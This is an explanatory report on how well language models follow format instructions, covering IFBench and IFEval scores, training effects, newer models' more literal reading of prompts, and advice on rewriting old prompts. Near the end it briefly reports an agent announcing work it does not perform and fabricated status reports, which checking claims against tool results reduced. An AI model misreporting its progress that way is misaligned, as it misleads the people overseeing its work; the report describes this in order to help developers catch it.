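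In mid-2025, Pyatkin and colleagues found that the leading models Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B scored below 50% on IFBench, though OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored higher. By November 2026, Grok 4.3 led the *IFBench Benchmark*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, which runs the tests itself. Grok 4.3 scored 83.3%, and Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 both scored 82.9%, a difference of about one prompt in 300.

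The two sets of results may differ in scoring and settings, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. But a rise of over 30 points is probably too large to be explained mainly by such differences.

Most of the improvement came before spring 2026. In April, according to Doroshenko's newsletter, a version of Grok 4.20 scored 81.2% and ranked second among 390 entries. Unless Artificial Analysis has since rescored or removed models, the leader then scored between 81.2% and 83.3%, so the top score has risen by at most about 2 points in seven months.

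Some of the earlier gains may come from training on the benchmarks' constraints. IFBench's constraints have been public since 2025, so developers can train on them as they did on IFEval's. On Mao and Chen's newer test, GPT-5.5 still broke at least one constraint in about half of its replies when the prompts had one level of nesting.

None of the top three models on IFBench is a Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen or Kimi model, but this doesn't show that the newest models in those families do worse, because Artificial Analysis may not have run them all on IFBench. The test is no longer in its main index. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* ranks the two models' intelligence with ten other tests. A buyer who wants to know which of the latest flagship models follows format constraints best will have to test them.

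### Size, release date, thinking and training

Among small models, release date can matter more than size. In Dong and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B scored 85.2% on the original IFEval prompts, 12 points more than the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B. Doubling the size to Qwen3-8B added only 2.4 points. Size still mattered a lot at the very small end, where Qwen3-0.6B scored 58.0%.

Newer Qwen models show a similar pattern. Wizwand's *Knowledge & Instruction Following on IFEval (Accuracy)*, a collection of published results, lists Qwen3.5 models at 79.5% with 2 billion parameters, 90.0% with 4 billion and 91.3% with 9 billion. In Wizwand's *Instruction on IFEval*, the 4-billion-parameter model scores 89.8%, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is 18 times as large, scores 84.3%. The sources of these scores may have used different settings, so this comparison between generations is less reliable than the one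 by Dong and colleagues.

Size also doesn't predict how models from different developers rank. Pyatkin and colleagues gave five older models the same prompts, with up to five constraints each. Qwen 72B met every constraint in 26% of its replies, compared with 21% for Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than five times as many parameters, and 6% for Llama 3 8B.

Thinking mode raised GPT-5's score a lot in the FlagEval team's test but slightly lowered the Qwen3 models' scores in Senthil Kumar's test. Comparing one model with thinking on to another with it off therefore provides only weak evidence about either family.

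The best evidence on training comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who applied RLVR on format constraints to small tuned models from three families:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

Training models to follow precise instructions narrowed the gap between the best and worst model on IFBench from nearly 15 points to 1.3. Much of the original difference between families therefore probably came from how much each developer had already done this kind of training. The base model may still matter, since the gap on IFEval only shrank from 19 points to 18. The comparison covered only small models and did not measure the quality of their answers, which this training can lower.

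### Do families differ in kind?

Model families and generations seem to differ mostly in how often they fail. The five models in Pyatkin and colleagues' test tended to pass the same easy prompts and fail the same hard ones, and in EvolIF even GPT-5 did worst on a group of constraints that were also hard for most other models. Small open models made far more empty promises than GPT-6.1 Sol, but both made them.

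Pyatkin and colleagues examined the IFBench replies of four models and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each reply answered the request, ignoring the constraint. Replies from Tulu 3 70B that satisfied the constraint also tended to answer the request well, while for Qwen2.5-72B, satisfying the constraint was more often associated with a poor answer. The researchers conclude that Qwen tends to prioritize the constraint, but the correlation alone shows only that it often did one of the two well at the expense of the other. IFBench scores don't measure this difference, which matters to a developer choosing between these models.

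Models also differ in which formats they follow reliably. Two Phi-3 models scored almost zero when they had to answer with a letter but did well with numbers. Tuning made Mistral better at using both letters and Roman numerals. When Purpura and colleagues required dashes as bullets, Llama 3.3 70B used them nearly every time, and a small DeepSeek-R1 model hardly ever did.

Models in the same family don't always share these habits. In Zhan and colleagues' test, one rewording of a length requirement made Claude Haiku 4.5 fail nearly every time but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who has tested a prompt on one Claude model can't assume it will work on another.

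### More literal models

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have told developers that their newer models take instructions more literally. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* says the company trained the model to follow instructions more closely than its predecessors, which guessed more freely at what the user meant. The *Prompt Migration Guide*, also for GPT-4.1, warns that a poorly phrased instruction can now have unexpected results. Anthropic told users of Claude 4 that they might have to ask for the "above and beyond" behaviour they liked in earlier models.

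When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic said that earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, and advised users to adjust their prompts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly describes that model's interpretation of prompts as "literal and thorough".

These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and the guides don't include scores to support them. They are more credible than ordinary marketing because the companies admit that prompts written for an older model may stop working well, and because the two companies' accounts agree. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of literalness. One could give several generations of models a list of ten items with a formatting instruction for the first, and count how often each model applies it to the other nine.

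According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next on its own, particularly at low effort, a setting that limits how much it thinks. If a user wants a format throughout a document, Anthropic recommends stating that it applies to every section. This literalness makes the output more predictable for software, but a person who expects the model to infer obvious but unstated instructions may find it less helpful.

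A model that follows instructions literally can also infer what a user wants. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the earlier GPT-5.6 as better at inferring the user's goal from context, so developers often don't need to prescribe every step. OpenAI still advises them to state firm constraints and specify which ambiguities the model should ask about.

### When better obedience looks like a decline

Anthropic gives an example of how following instructions better can make a model look less capable. Many developers use models to find bugs in code and measure recall, the share of known bugs that the model reports. If the prompt says to report only serious problems, Opus 4.8 may find more bugs than an older model but leave out the minor ones as instructed, which can lower its recall.

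Suppose a program has 20 bugs, 5 of them serious, and a prompt asks two models to report only the serious ones. The older model finds 12 bugs and reports them all despite the instruction, so its recall across all 20 bugs is 60%. The newer model finds 16, including all the serious ones, but reports only those 5, so its recall is 25%. Anthropic suggests asking for every bug with an estimate of its severity, then filtering the list.

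A more literal reading of prompts may also explain a public disagreement about Opus 4.7. Anthropic had announced a substantial improvement in instruction following, but The Product Compass, a newsletter, reported that Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.7 in that category on Arena, a site where users vote between models' replies. The newsletter found that Opus 4.7 did worse when prompts were vague, as one would expect from a more literal model, since a vague prompt gives it less to follow. But votes also reflect which reply people like, so they don't show whether the model followed the instructions.

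### Rewriting old prompts

The companies mainly advise shortening old prompts. OpenAI recommends starting afresh with the smallest prompt that works for GPT-5.5, because detailed instructions written to keep an older model on track can make the newer one's answers mechanical. It also recommends reserving words such as "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower output quality. One short request for brevity works as well as a list of habits to avoid.

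Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it removed over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, for its more advanced models. Shorter prompts may help because models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows, as Harada and colleagues found.

An instruction can also become unnecessary with a newer model. GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than earlier models, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests reconsidering any old instruction to "be concise", which might shorten answers that are already brief.

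Conflicting instructions may also cause more trouble. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but more sensitive to instructions in files an agent reads, such as a project's standing rules. If one of these files is unclear or contradicts the user, the model may stop work early. OpenAI recommends checking the files and stating that the user's instructions take priority.

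Both companies still recommend using software to enforce the schema when the format is strict. Developers could once make Claude begin its reply with a brace by writing the start of the reply themselves, but Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude 4.6. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of this method unnecessary. But it also recommends removing the occasional introductory phrase from the output afterwards, and it lists JSON output among the topics that need special guidance for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

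### Suggesting instead of doing

More literal models can also fail to act when a user phrases a request as a question. Anthropic warns that if someone asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted it to edit the file. A direct request such as "change this function" avoids the problem.

GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier OpenAI models to ask for clarification, and GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for approval when the user's intent is unclear. Asking is the right choice when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. OpenAI also offers developers a prompt that tells GPT-6 to treat "can you..." as a request for action and not to stop at acknowledging that it can do the task. Acknowledge-only replies therefore probably still occur, though OpenAI's guide doesn't include figures on how common they are.

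Anthropic reports a rarer failure in Claude Fable 5, which occasionally ends its turn deep into a long session by saying what it will run next without making the tool call. Replying "continue" restarts it, but an agent working overnight has nobody to do this. For such agents, Anthropic suggests a standing instruction to check the last paragraph before stopping and do any promised work immediately. It also recommends having the model check each progress claim against a tool result, which it says nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests.

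A developer can catch many of these changes by keeping a set of real prompts, with a verifier for each, and running them on every new version before switching. It helps to include some loosely worded requests, because a more literal model may pass every strict format test and still do less than users expect.
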